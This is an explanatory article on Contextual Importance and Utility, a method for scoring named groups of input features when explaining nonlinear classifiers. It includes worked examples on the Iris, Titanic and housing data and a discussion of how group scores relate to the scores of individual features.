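# Explaining nonlinear classifiers with intermediate concepts

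## Why explain a classifier by groups of features

An intermediate concept is a named group of input features treated as a single item when explaining a classifier's decision. For example, if a program identifies the species of an iris from four measurements, petal length and petal width can be grouped as "petal size and shape". The main method for scoring these groups is Contextual Importance and Utility, which the computer scientist Kary Främling developed from 1992 on. It gives any group two scores, one for how much changing the group's values could change the classifier's output and one for how favourable the current values are. The method is part of explainable AI, the field concerned with making the results of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them.

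A *feature* is one raw input of the classifier, such as petal length. An *instance* is the single case being explained, with all its feature values. A *group* is any set of features that an analyst varies together, and an *intermediate concept* is a group with a name. The *vocabulary* of an explanation is the list of these names and the features that belong to each. Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, allows several names for the same group, so a botanist and a schoolchild can get different words for the same two measurements. The names are not part of the classifier, so changing them requires no retraining. Other work in the field often uses "concept" differently. For example, *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses it for ideas that are not explicit in the data features and that researchers look for among the neurons of a network.

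### The Iris data and nonlinear classifiers

The usual small example is the Iris data set, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. It describes 150 flowers of three species, *Iris setosa*, *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica*. The four features of each flower are the length and width of its sepals (the outer leaves of the blossom) and of its petals.

A classifier for these data is a function that takes the four measurements and returns three scores, one per species. The scores are usually estimated probabilities between 0 and 1, and the species with the highest score is the prediction.

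Such a function can be linear or nonlinear, and Främling illustrated the difference with functions of two inputs. In the linear function y = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.07 to the output, whatever the starting value of x₂. In the nonlinear function y = (√x₁ + x₂²)/2, raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.015 if x₂ starts at 0.1 and 0.095 if it starts at 0.9, so no single number describes the effect of x₂. The probability of versicolor is also nonlinear. Versicolor petals are mostly larger than those of setosa and smaller than those of virginica, so the probability has to rise with petal size and then fall.

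Nonlinear functions can also contain an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The function with the square root has none, since x₂ has the same effect whatever x₁ is. Most trained classifiers have interactions, and these matter more for explanation than curved lines do.

### One feature at a time

A natural way to explain a nonlinear classifier is to measure how its output for a given instance would respond to a small change in each feature. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) did this for the Iris dataset in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They reduced the task to distinguishing versicolor from the other two species, and randomly split the flowers into 100 for training and 50 for testing. Their classifier used the labels of the four most similar training flowers and misclassified 4 of the 50 test flowers.

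A classifier of this kind outputs a bare label, and a label has no slope. Baehrens and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth stand-in to the labels, a Parzen window, which estimates the probability of a class at any point from the distances to the training flowers. For an instance x₀ with the label g(x₀), the explanation is then the gradient

ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g(x₀) | X = x), taken at x = x₀.

This is a list of four numbers, one per feature. Each number is how fast the probability of a *different* label grows as that feature increases. For a setosa flower, a large positive number for petal length means that a slightly longer petal would make the versicolor label more probable.

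The gradients differ between the two species that are not versicolor, as expected, because setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and virginica has larger ones. Baehrens and colleagues described this result by naming the combination of petal length and petal width as the most important feature, rather than discussing each feature separately. They pointed out that the product of the two is roughly the area of the petal. The gradient has no entry for petal area, so the people reading the scatter plots had to supply that concept.

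### Where lists of single features break down

With four features, a reader can do this grouping by eye. Baehrens and colleagues also explained two models with many more features. One classifies handwritten digits from 256 pixels, and the other uses counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. The digit explanations make sense only as pictures, which show that a "two" lacks the strokes that would complete an "eight". For the compounds, a ranking of all 142 features was informative. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to promote mutations came close to the top, and the five that counteract them had a mean rank of 138. But the chemists' two categories made the ranking readable, and someone who wants to know why the model flagged one compound is unlikely to work through 142 entries.

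Correlation between features can also make explanations misleading. Long iris petals tend to be wide, so a classifier can rely on length, width or both with much the same accuracy. If it relies on both, each may look weak alone even though petal size determines the output. Changing the length while keeping the width fixed can also produce a flower unlike any in the training data, for which the classifier's output may mean little. *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar, 2019) raises this objection against LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around the instance. LIME samples its points without regard to correlation, which can lead to false explanations. Varying length and width as one group shows the whole effect of petal size. It does little to prevent unrealistic inputs,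 since a random length and a random width can make a very odd petal.

Interactions are the most serious case, because they can make a list of single effects plainly wrong about the classifier. *Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2022) uses the example of the logical function OR, whose output is 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, switching off either one leaves the output at 1, so neither has any importance on its own, but switching off both changes the output to 0. Gradients have the same problem, since both slopes of x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, a smooth version of OR, are zero at (1, 1).

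XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, produces the opposite error. Changing either input alone can move the output across its full range, so adding the two effects gives twice the largest possible change. Varying the two inputs as a group gives the correct importance for both OR and XOR, because together the inputs fully determine the output.

Real models have interactions of this kind. In the mutation model of Baehrens and colleagues, a substructure called an epoxide raised the predicted risk for almost all the compounds that contained it, except steroids, for which the slope was slightly negative. Chemists had described this immunity in 1983. An explanation that gave the epoxide one fixed effect would mislead a chemist about either steroids or the other compounds.

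Grouping features does not solve the problem of zero gradients. Baehrens and colleagues noted that their gradient is zero at the centre of a cluster, where the probability of the assigned class peaks, so a very typical flower can end up with an empty explanation. The curvature there can still show which feature matters, but not in which direction, and it does not help where the probability is completely flat. The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to the features, singly or in groups. Contextual Importance and Utility does this, and its two scores come from decision theory.

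### Importance and utility in a weighted sum

Decision theory distinguishes how much a criterion counts from how well an option does on it, while everyday talk of "important factors" conflates the two. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, illustrates the distinction with a student's average grade. The *importance* of a course is its weight, which is its share of all credits. The *utility* is the student's grade in the course, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The importance is the same whether the student fails or excels.

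Suppose a student takes four courses, which fall into two groups.

| Course or group | Importance | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Statistics | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| **Mathematics** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| History | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| French | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| **Humanities** | 0.4 | 0.825 | 0.33 |
| **All courses** | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average is 0.69, which a university that grades from 4 to 10 would report as 8.14. We can explain it by four courses or by two groups, and the products of weight and utility add up to the same total. In a weighted sum, the importance of a group is the sum of its members' weights (Patil and Främling, 2023, *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*). The importance of a member within its group is its weight divided by that sum, so algebra's importance within mathematics is two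 thirds. The utility of a group is the weighted mean of its members' utilities.

The general formula is

u(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ),

where the weights w are positive and sum to 1, and each utility function u₁, u₂ and so on turns the raw value of one criterion into a number between 0 and 1. This is the additive form of multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision theory that models how people judge options with several attributes. A utility function carries a point of view as well as a scale. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, give the example of house prices, where a high price might have a utility near 1 for one person and near 0 for a buyer.

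Importance and utility differ from *influence*, which is measured against a reference level. If the average student gets 0.7 in algebra, this student's 0.5 contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 less than the average grade would. Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline, measure influence in this sense. For a student with 0.7 in algebra, the influence of algebra would be zero even though it carries the most credits. This is Främling's main reason for reporting importance and utility separately.

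The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, groups criteria to support practical decisions. Decision makers break their goal into broad criteria and break each of those into narrower ones. They then compare criteria in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance of one over the other), and derive the weights from these comparisons. The result is essentially a weighted sum that one can read at any level of the hierarchy. A car dealer's model might contain boot volume, engine power, fuel consumption and a dozen other entries, while the buyer hears only that the car has a good size and a reasonable price and that both count heavily. The weights depend on what people have in mind when they make the comparisons, and Ahonen-Jonnarth, Andersson and Bökman (2022) point out in *How do people aggregate value?* that it is unclear how people understand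 models built on the importance of criteria.

A weighted sum also cannot represent interactions between attributes, so it fits a person's preferences only if their view of one attribute does not depend on the values of the others. Such dependence is common. In Främling's example, −20°C is uncomfortable in a T-shirt and 20°C is uncomfortable in winter clothes, so neither temperature has a fixed utility. Importance changes too, because the outdoor temperature hardly affects somebody who has gone indoors. The word "contextual" in the method's name refers to this dependence.

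### From waste sites to neural networks

The method arose from the problem of choosing a waste disposal site in the Rhône-Alpes region of France from over 3,000 candidates, using 15 criteria. Anjomshoae and colleagues recount that the work began with the Analytic Hierarchy Process and ELECTRE, two established methods for decisions with several criteria, and with a rule-based expert system. All three needed weights, parameters or rules that experts, politicians and other parties had to agree on, and opponents of the outcome could always call them subjective.

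A neural network trained on data from existing sites offered at best a partial way around the quarrel, since it would reproduce whatever preferences shaped the choice of those sites. It also brought a new difficulty, because none of its many internal weights measures the importance of a criterion, and people who learn that a waste site is coming to their town will want reasons.

Främling kept importance and utility but gave up the weighted sum. In his method, one varies the criteria of interest, holds all others at the site's values and observes the network's output. Importance depends on how far the output can move, and utility on where the current output lies within that range. Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, dates the first presentation of the method to 1992, although his 2022 paper dates the proposal to 1995. Främling and Graillot (1995), in *Extracting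 Explanations from Neural Networks*, combined the method with a type of network called INKA, whose properties make explanations easier to extract, and Främling's 1996 doctoral thesis set the method out formally. Other researchers in the 1990s mostly tried to turn trained networks into sets of rules, which tended to grow very large.

Främling and colleagues found no papers on the method published between 1996 and 2019. During that period, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), a method based on Shapley values, made lists of single-feature influences the common form of explanation. Främling founded a research group for explainable AI in Sweden in 2017, according to Umeå University's *XAI* page. In 2019, Främling's paper with Anjomshoae and Najjar revived the method, using car selection and Iris as examples. Software for R and Python followed, and Främling completely rewrote the Python package at the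 end of 2023. The package lets users score and name any group of features.

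## How the importance and utility of a group are computed

The calculation needs a model that returns an output for any input, one instance to explain, and a range of allowed values for each feature. It does not need the training data, although the software usually reads the allowed ranges from them. It has five steps:

1. Fix the instance and the output to explain, such as the probability that a certain flower is a versicolor.
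2. Choose a group of features, G. A group can contain one feature, several or all of them.
3. Vary the features in G over their allowed values, in combination, while all other features keep the instance's values.
4. Record the lowest output, ymin(G), and the highest, ymax(G). These are the ends of the group's *output range*.
5. Compare the width of this range with a reference range, and find where the instance's own output lies within it.

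The last step produces the two scores. *Contextual importance* (CI) is

CI(G) = (ymax(G) − ymin(G)) / (MAX − MIN),

where MIN and MAX are the lowest and highest values that the output can take at all. For a probability they are 0 and 1, so CI is simply the width of the group's output range. *Contextual utility* (CU) is

CU(G) = (y − ymin(G)) / (ymax(G) − ymin(G)),

where y is the output for the unchanged instance.

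A CI of 0 means that no change to the group affects the output, and a CI of 1 means that changing the group alone can move the output across its whole range. A CU of 0 means that the group's current values are the least favourable for this output, and a CU of 1 means that they are the most favourable. Only step 4 is difficult in practice, because for most models the extremes cannot be derived from a formula. The software estimates them from a sample of inputs instead.

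### A worked example

The calculation can be done by hand for the nonlinear function y = (√x₁ + x₂²)/2, where both features run from 0 to 1. Främling uses the instance (0.1, 0.2), for which the output is (0.316 + 0.04)/2 = 0.178. To score x₁, we hold x₂ at 0.2 and vary x₁ from 0 to 1, which raises the output from 0.02 to 0.52. To score x₂, we hold x₁ at 0.1 and vary x₂ from 0 to 1.

| Group | Lowest output | Highest output | CI | CU |
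|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.020 | 0.520 | 0.5 | 0.316 |
| x₂ | 0.158 | 0.658 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.178 |

The two features are equally important, since each can move the output by half its range. Their utilities differ a lot, though, and x₂ has the lower utility despite its higher raw value, because squaring a small number shrinks it and taking its square root enlarges it.

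A gradient would rank the features differently. The slopes at this point are 0.79 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, which makes x₁ look about four times as strong. Both results are correct, but the slope measures the effect of a tiny step, while CI measures the largest possible change. This difference is easy to miss in short descriptions of the method. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, describes CI as the possible change when a feature varies "within its local context". The context is local only because the other features keep this instance's values. The features in the group vary over their whole allowed range, even far from the instance.

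A reader can check the scores of a single feature on a graph of the output against that feature. CI is the vertical distance between the curve's lowest and highest points, as a share of the reference range. CU is the instance's height above the lowest point, as a share of that distance. For two features, the graph is a surface. Larger groups can't be graphed this way, so the reader has to trust the search for the lowest and highest outputs.

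The procedure returns the weights and utilities of decision theory when the model is a weighted sum. For the student whose four grades average 0.69, varying both mathematics grades from 0 to 1 moves the average between 0.33 and 0.93. Mathematics therefore has a CI of 0.6 and a CU of (0.69 − 0.33)/0.6 = 0.6, which equal its weight and utility. CI is the same for every instance in a linear model like this one, as Främling points out, but it can differ between instances in a nonlinear model.

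### Explaining a concept by its members

A student who learns that mathematics has an importance of 0.6 may want to know which course is responsible. For such questions there is a relative form of CI, which divides by the output range of a larger group H instead of the whole range of the output:

CI(G, H) = (ymax(G) − ymin(G)) / (ymax(H) − ymin(H)).

Here every feature of G must also belong to H. Varying algebra alone moves the average between 0.49 and 0.89, a width of 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.6 gives two thirds, the same as the course weights give. The formula for CU stays the same because it does not use the reference range.

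The relative score also equals the ordinary CI of G divided by the ordinary CI of H, so anyone with both numbers can compute it without access to the model. *Counterfactual, Contrastive, and Hierarchical Explanations with Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2023) uses the relative score to explain a house price at two levels. One chart lists nine concepts, such as "Basement" and "House condition", and another breaks "House condition" down into six features, including the year of construction and the overall quality.

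The relative score still describes how a member contributes to the concept's effect on the model's final output, the price, because the model does not calculate "house condition" as an intermediate value. A feature can also have a high relative CI but little effect on the output. If a concept has a CI of 0.05 and one of its members has a CI of 0.04, the member scores 0.8 within the concept but can change the output by only 4% of its range. A chart of a concept's members therefore needs to show the concept's own CI as well.

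Främling's papers use different reference ranges for the model as a whole. In 2020, Främling divided by a predefined range, the values that the output can take by definition. A trained model may never reach the ends of that range, so even the group of all features can score below 1. In his Iris example, all four measurements together score 0.92 for virginica. In 2022, Främling made the relative form the general definition, with H as the group of all features when the whole output is the reference. All features together then score exactly 1, because the formula divides their range by itself.

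The change matters less in practice than in theory. For classifiers, Främling takes the output range for all features to be 0 to 1 and rarely estimates it. That agrees with the general definition only if the model can produce outputs of 0 and 1. If its outputs span 0.92, a group that can move the output by 0.46 has a CI of 0.46 with the predefined range and 0.5 with the range the model can reach.

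### Outputs that are not probabilities

Regression models predict a quantity, such as a price, so their outputs are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. Främling and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with the function y = sin(r)/r, where r is the distance of the point (x₁, x₂) from the origin. Its graph looks like a sombrero. When both features are between −10 and 10, the output runs from −0.217 to 1, so the reference range is 1.217 wide.

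At the point (−7.5, −1.5) the output is 0.128. Varying x₁ moves the output between −0.217 and 0.664, which gives x₁ a CI of 0.881/1.217 = 0.724 and a CU of 0.345/0.881 = 0.392. Varying x₂ moves it only between −0.091 and 0.128, so x₂ has a CI of 0.18 and a CU of 1. Changing x₁ could therefore raise the output, but x₂ is already at its best value.

The range of a trained model's possible outputs is usually unknown, so Främling suggests using the lowest and highest values in the training set. CI then depends partly on the training data. For example, one very expensive house widens the reference range and lowers the CI of every group.

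These calculations treat a high output as good, but whether it is good depends on the user. A utility function u(y), applied here to the output instead of a single criterion, accounts for this. Främling uses the Boston Housing data, where home values range from $5,000 to $50,000. With y in thousands of dollars, a seller's utility is (y − 5)/45 and a buyer's is (50 − y)/45.

Suppose a model values a home at $41,000, and changing one group of features could move that value between $20,000 and $47,000. The group's CI is 27/45 = 0.6 for both the seller and the buyer. Its CU is 21/27 = 0.78 for the seller, who prefers a higher value, and 6/27 = 0.22 for the buyer, who prefers a lower one. Reversing the preference always changes CU to 1 − CU and doesn't affect CI.

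The general definitions use the utility u in place of the output y. CI is the width of the group's range of utilities divided by the width of the reference range of utilities, and CU is the position of the current utility within the group's range. If u is a straight line, u(y) = Ay + b, one can compute both directly from the raw outputs. CU then measures the distance from ymin when A is positive and from ymax when A is negative. Främling notes that his earlier definitions did not handle negative A correctly, so computing the buyer's scores requires the 2022 version.

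Främling leaves aside other shapes of utility function. For a model that predicts room temperature, for example, the best output is somewhere in the middle. If a group can move the temperature from too cold to too hot, the raw-output formulas would give the hottest room a CU of 1, even though a milder temperature would be better.

For a classifier, the probability of a class is used directly as its utility, so "favourable" only means favourable to that class. For example, a patient's symptoms can have a CU of 1 for a serious illness. Anjomshoae and colleagues avoid this confusion in their Iris explanations by describing high utilities as "typical" and "very typical" instead of "good".

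### Groups that have no effect

If a group cannot change the output, ymin(G) and ymax(G) are equal, so its CI is 0 and its CU is undefined because the formula becomes 0/0. This can happen even with a function as simple as logical OR. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, changing x₁ does not affect the output, so x₁ has a CI of 0 and an undefined CU, while x₂ has a CI and a CU of 1. When both inputs are 1, the CU of each input alone is undefined, but the pair has a CI and a CU of 1.

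An undefined utility is reasonable, because no value of such a group is better or worse than any other. But a table or chart may print it as 0, which normally means the worst possible value. In Främling's scores for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, race has a CI of 0.000 and a CU of 0.000. Anyone who read only the CU would conclude that the person's race counted against them as heavily as possible, when according to the CI it made no difference.

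Very small values of CI cause a similar problem. If a group can move a probability only between 0.500 and 0.502, an output of 0.502 gives it a CU of 1. This value is correct but trivial, and a small error in either extreme could change it a lot. It is safest to ignore CU when CI is close to 0.

### Recovering the output range from published scores

Papers usually print CI and CU but not the output ranges behind them. For outputs that run from 0 to 1, the ranges are easy to recover. CI is the width of the range, and CI × CU is the distance from its lower end to the current output, so

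lowest output = y − CI × CU,
highest output = lowest output + CI.

Främling explains a model that predicts survival on the Titanic, using the example of "Johnny D", an 8-year-old boy travelling alone in first class. The model gives him a 0.61 probability of survival. The last two columns of this table are calculated from his scores.

| Feature | CI | CU | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age: 8 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
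| Sex: male | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Parents or children aboard: 0 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Fare: 72 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Siblings or spouse aboard: 0 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Class: first | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The ranges are easier to understand than the scores. Changing only Johnny's age could lower his probability of survival to about zero or raise it by at most 0.06. A girl with otherwise identical data would have a probability of 0.88. In general, the output could fall by at most CI × CU or rise by at most CI × (1 − CU). Främling's software can draw these two amounts as the solid and transparent parts of a bar. Each range holds only while the other features stay the same, so one cannot add up the possible gains.

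The same arithmetic shows that the capital gains scores in Främling's income example are either wrong or belong to someone else. He reports a predicted probability of 0.863, with a CI of 0.241 and a CU of 0.218 for capital gains. The highest output would then be 0.863 − 0.053 + 0.241 = 1.05, which is impossible for a probability. He also describes this person's capital gains as among the best possible, which does not fit a CU of 0.218.

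If the output has a different range, CI must be multiplied by MAX − MIN before the formulas are used. A relative CI must also be multiplied by the concept's own CI.

### Contextual influence

To allow comparisons with the influences that LIME and SHAP report, Främling combined his two scores into *contextual influence*:

φ = CI × (CU − r),

where r is a reference level between 0 and 1. The default is 0.5, the middle of the group's range. With this value, Johnny's age has an influence of 0.67 × (0.91 − 0.5) = 0.27. For a probability, φ is the distance between the current output and a reference point inside the group's output range, here 0.61 − 0.335. Its possible values run from −r to 1 − r. It also has a natural value of 0 for groups that have no effect, even though their CU is undefined.

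The 2022 definition also multiplies the result by the width of a scale the user chooses. Främling used a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every value, as he and his colleagues had done in 2021. He later dropped this factor from the formula, but not from all his results. In the 2023 paper that compares importance with influence, he gives Johnny's age a CI of 0.637 and a CU of 0.899. The paper's formula then gives an influence of 0.254, but the table lists twice that, 0.508. Other tables in the same paper follow the formula, so φ is worth recalculating before comparing values from different tables or papers.

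Whether an influence is positive or negative can depend on the reference level, r. In the same scores, Johnny's fare has a CI of 0.210 and a CU of 0.373. Its influence is −0.027 if r is 0.5, but +0.010 if r is 0.325, the average probability of survival that Främling uses in his other 2023 paper.

Främling chose the average probability as r so as to have the same reference value as SHAP. SHAP uses the average as one fixed reference output, whereas contextual influence uses r as a relative position in each group's own range of outputs. In the 2024 example, the average probability of survival is 0.404. Setting r to 0.404 gives a reference output of 0.27 for Johnny's age and 0.72 for his sex. Unlike SHAP values, the influences need not add up to the difference between the average probability and the prediction.

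Influence also loses information, since one cannot get CI and CU back from φ alone.

### Comparing two instances

People often want to know why one case came out differently from another. Anjomshoae and colleagues offered "contrastive" explanations in 2019, but for the Iris dataset these were separate lists of scores for the species the model had rejected, and readers had to compare them themselves. Främling now holds that separate explanations for A and B are not contrastive, because they do not identify the differences.

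Contextual influence can do this if the reference level comes from the other instance. The contrast between A and B for a group is

φ = CI of A × (CU of A − CU of B).

Suppose another student has utilities of 0.8 in mathematics and 0.7 in the humanities, for an average of 0.76. Compared with this student, ours has a contrast of 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.12 in mathematics and 0.4 × (0.825 − 0.7) = +0.05 in the humanities. The contrasts add up to −0.07, the difference between the two students' averages, because the importances in a weighted sum are the same for every student.

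In a nonlinear model, the direction of the comparison matters. According to the manual of Främling's R package (2025), the CU of the second instance is the baseline for the first. The importance therefore comes from the first instance, so swapping the two changes the size of the values as well as their signs.

Främling applied this to two expensive houses with predicted prices of $740,222 and $568,000. The basement of the more expensive house came out about 14% better, and he remarked that one might wonder what 14% means for a basement. Under the formula, it means 14% of the reference range of prices. With a reference range of $700,000, the predicted price of the more expensive house would be about $98,000 lower if its basement had the same relative position within that house's output range as the other basement has within the other house's range.

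The contrast between two houses' basements does not show how the predicted prices would change if the basements were exchanged. Each CU depends on the rest of the house, so if the model contains interactions, two identical basements can have different utilities and a nonzero contrast. To see how the cheaper house's basement would affect the predicted price of the more expensive house, one can copy the basement features into the more expensive house and run the model again.

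The contrast can also compare two outputs for a single instance. An example in the R manual shows why a flower is a versicolor and not a virginica. CI and CU come from the versicolor output, and the CU for virginica is the reference level. A feature then gets a large positive score if it is important for the versicolor output and its value suits versicolor much better than virginica.

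## How a group's scores relate to those of its features

The individual CI and CU scores of petal length and petal width are not enough to calculate the scores of the two together. For any model, however, a group's output range contains the output range of every subset of the group.

The proof is short. Let S be a subset of the group G. Changing only the features in S is one way of changing G, namely the way that leaves the rest of G at the instance's values. G can therefore reach every output that S can reach, so

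ymin(G) ≤ ymin(S) ≤ y ≤ ymax(S) ≤ ymax(G).

Dividing both widths by the same reference range gives CI(G) ≥ CI(S). A group is at least as important as its most important member.

Främling proved the rule in 2022 for the samples that the software uses. As their number grows without limit, the samples for G come to include those for S. This isn't guaranteed with a hundred random samples, so the estimated CI of a pair can be lower than that of one of its members. If it is, the search has missed an extreme value.

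The rule also restricts utility indirectly. The possible fall in the output, CI × CU, and the possible rise, CI × (1 − CU), are both at least as large for the group as for any member. However, a group's CU can be higher or lower than the CUs of all its members. The group's CI can also be larger or smaller than the sum of its members' CIs.

### When the scores add up

Suppose that, with all other features at the instance's values, the output is a constant plus a separate term for each member of the group:

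f = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ).

If the members can vary independently, all the terms can take their lowest values at once, and likewise their highest. The width of the group's output range is then the sum of the members' widths, so

CI(G) = CI(x₁) + CI(x₂) + … + CI(xₖ).

The distance from the group's lowest output up to y is also the sum of the members' distances, so CI(G) × CU(G) equals the sum of the members' products CI × CU. Dividing by CI(G) gives

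CU(G) = [CI(x₁)CU(x₁) + … + CI(xₖ)CU(xₖ)] / [CI(x₁) + … + CI(xₖ)].

This is the same weighted average as in the example of the student's grades. Contextual influences add up too, provided they all use the same reference level.

The CIs of a concept's members can add up to the concept's CI even when the model is nonlinear, although Patil and Främling write that the model must be linear. The function (√x₁ + x₂²)/2 has two curved terms, yet in the earlier worked example the features' CIs add up to the pair's CI, and the weighted average of their utilities is the pair's CU. The terms may also depend on features outside the group. An interaction between petal length and sepal length can change the scores of petal length, but only an interaction between the two petal features can stop their scores from adding up.

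When a model outputs a probability, the CIs of individual features rarely add up to the CI of their group, even in simple models. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum z and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, if z = 8x₁ + 8x₂ − 4, with both features between 0 and 1, the probability at (1, 1) is almost exactly 1. Setting one feature to 0 lowers it only to 0.98, so each feature has a CI of 0.02. Setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.02, so the pair has a CI of 0.98. If z is the output instead, each feature has a CI of 0.5 and the pair has a CI of 1. So whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output.

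### Products and logical functions

The following functions are small enough to check by hand. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

| Function | Instance | Output | CI of each feature | CU of each feature | CI of the pair | CU of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| AND | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 0 |
| AND | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
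| OR | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product is the most misleading case because its CIs add up exactly, yet the pair's CU is 0.25 instead of the average, 0.5. Setting either feature to 0 already lowers the output from 0.25 to 0, so changing both can't lower it further. Setting either feature to 1 raises the output by 0.25, but setting both to 1 raises it by 0.75. Adding the single effects therefore overstates the possible fall by 0.25 and understates the possible rise by 0.25, and the two errors cancel out in the CI. A check for interactions should compare the falls (CI × CU) and the rises (CI × (1 − CU)) separately.

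Whether the single CIs add up to more or less than the joint CI also depends on the instance. For the product, the CI of x₁ is the value of x₂, and vice versa, while the pair always has a CI of 1. The single CIs therefore add up to 1.8 at (0.9, 0.9) but only 0.2 at (0.1, 0.1).

The gap can be much wider in larger groups. If the output is 1 only when all ten inputs are 1, and all ten are 0, then changing any nine of them has no effect. Every group of nine or fewer features therefore has a CI of 0, while the group of ten has a CI of 1, so checking all pairs for interactions would find nothing. The members' CIs can also add up to more than the group's CI, but by the subset rule their sum is at most the number of members times the group's CI. A function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its ten inputs are 1 reaches this limit, since every input has a CI of 1.

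### Reading joint scores against single scores

A joint CI well above the sum of the individual CIs means that each feature's current value masks the effect of changing the other. This can happen for two reasons, which the pair's CU distinguishes. With OR at (1, 1), the features are redundant because either is enough to keep the output high, and the pair's CU is 1. With AND at (0, 0), either feature is enough to keep the output low, so changing only one has no effect, and the pair's CU is 0.

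Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a sufficient income and a clean credit record. For an applicant who lacks only the income, income has a CI of 1. For an applicant who lacks both, a list of single features gives each a CI of 0, even though the decision depends on both. The list is therefore least informative for applicants who meet neither requirement.

A joint CI below the sum of the features' individual CIs means that their possible effects overlap. Each feature can cause a change that another could also cause, so the gains or losses listed for single features cannot simply be added together. This happens in Främling's iris network for both the sepal pair and the petal pair. The scores do not show how the effects overlap. AND at (1, 1) and XOR at (0, 1) have identical scores in the table, and telling them apart requires changing both inputs together,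 which gives an output of 0 for AND and 1 for XOR.

Patil and Främling's scores for Johnny D, the boy on the Titanic, show how hard the comparison can be. Their model gives him a 0.636 probability of survival. They combined the number of siblings or spouses aboard and the number of parents or children aboard into the concept "family". The two features' CIs are 0.256 and 0.244, which add up to 0.500, and the concept's CI is 0.498. These scores are close to what an additive model would produce, but they cannot establish that the model is additive. According to the utilities, changing the number of siblings could lower the probability but barely raise it, and changing the number of parents could only raise it. The two output ranges therefore lie end to end, and an interaction that affected only outputs between the ends of the combined range would leave the joint range unchanged.

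"Wealth", which combines fare and cabin class, has a CI of 0.388. In the list of single features, fare has a CI of 0.166 and class has 0.212, so their sum is 0.378, slightly below the joint score. But in the explanation of "wealth" by its members, fare has a relative CI of 0.66, which corresponds to an ordinary CI of 0.66 × 0.388 = 0.256. This raises the sum to 0.468, well above the joint score. Both results for fare imply a lowest output of about 0.56, but the highest output is 0.73 in the first and 0.82 in the second. The first search probably missed the fare that gives the highest output. A gap of a few hundredths between a joint score and a sum is therefore not evidence of an interaction.

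Influences are even less reliable for this purpose because they can have opposite signs. With a reference level of 0.5, the two members of "family" have influences of +0.126 and −0.122, which almost cancel. Patil and Främling warn that the small joint influence falsely suggests that "family" does not matter, when changing it could move the probability by half its range.

### Interaction in the model and correlation in the data

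Främling makes a stronger claim for groups in his 2024 paper, where he writes that dependencies between the features in a group "are automatically taken into account" by the definition of the method. In a footnote to his 2023 paper on importance and influence, he also says that intermediate concepts deal with dependencies, although he assumes independent features in the paper itself.

"Dependency" here can mean an interaction between features in the model or a correlation between them in the data. The claim is correct for interactions within a group, because varying the features together includes all their combined effects. Främling's 2022 paper, which he cites in support, uses "dependent" in this sense when it discusses OR and XOR.

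For correlation, the claim is wrong. The formulas for CI and CU use the model, the instance and the allowed ranges, but not how often values occur together. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example in which students get four exam points for doing their homework and four for studying at least ten hours. Half the students do their homework, half study at least ten hours, and 75% do both or neither. Homework alone explains 9 of the variance in points, study time alone explains 9, and the two together explain 12. If the two habits were independent, these figures would be 4, 4 and 8. The CIs are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in both cases.

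Correlation does affect CI indirectly, through what the model learns. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a linear model trained with Lasso tends to pick one feature from a correlated set and ignore the rest, whereas Elastic Net spreads the weight among them. If two genes' activity rises and falls together, their individual CIs will differ greatly between the two models, but their CI as a group may be much the same. This is an advantage of groups, and it explains Främling's observation that correlated house features look unimportant alone and important together.

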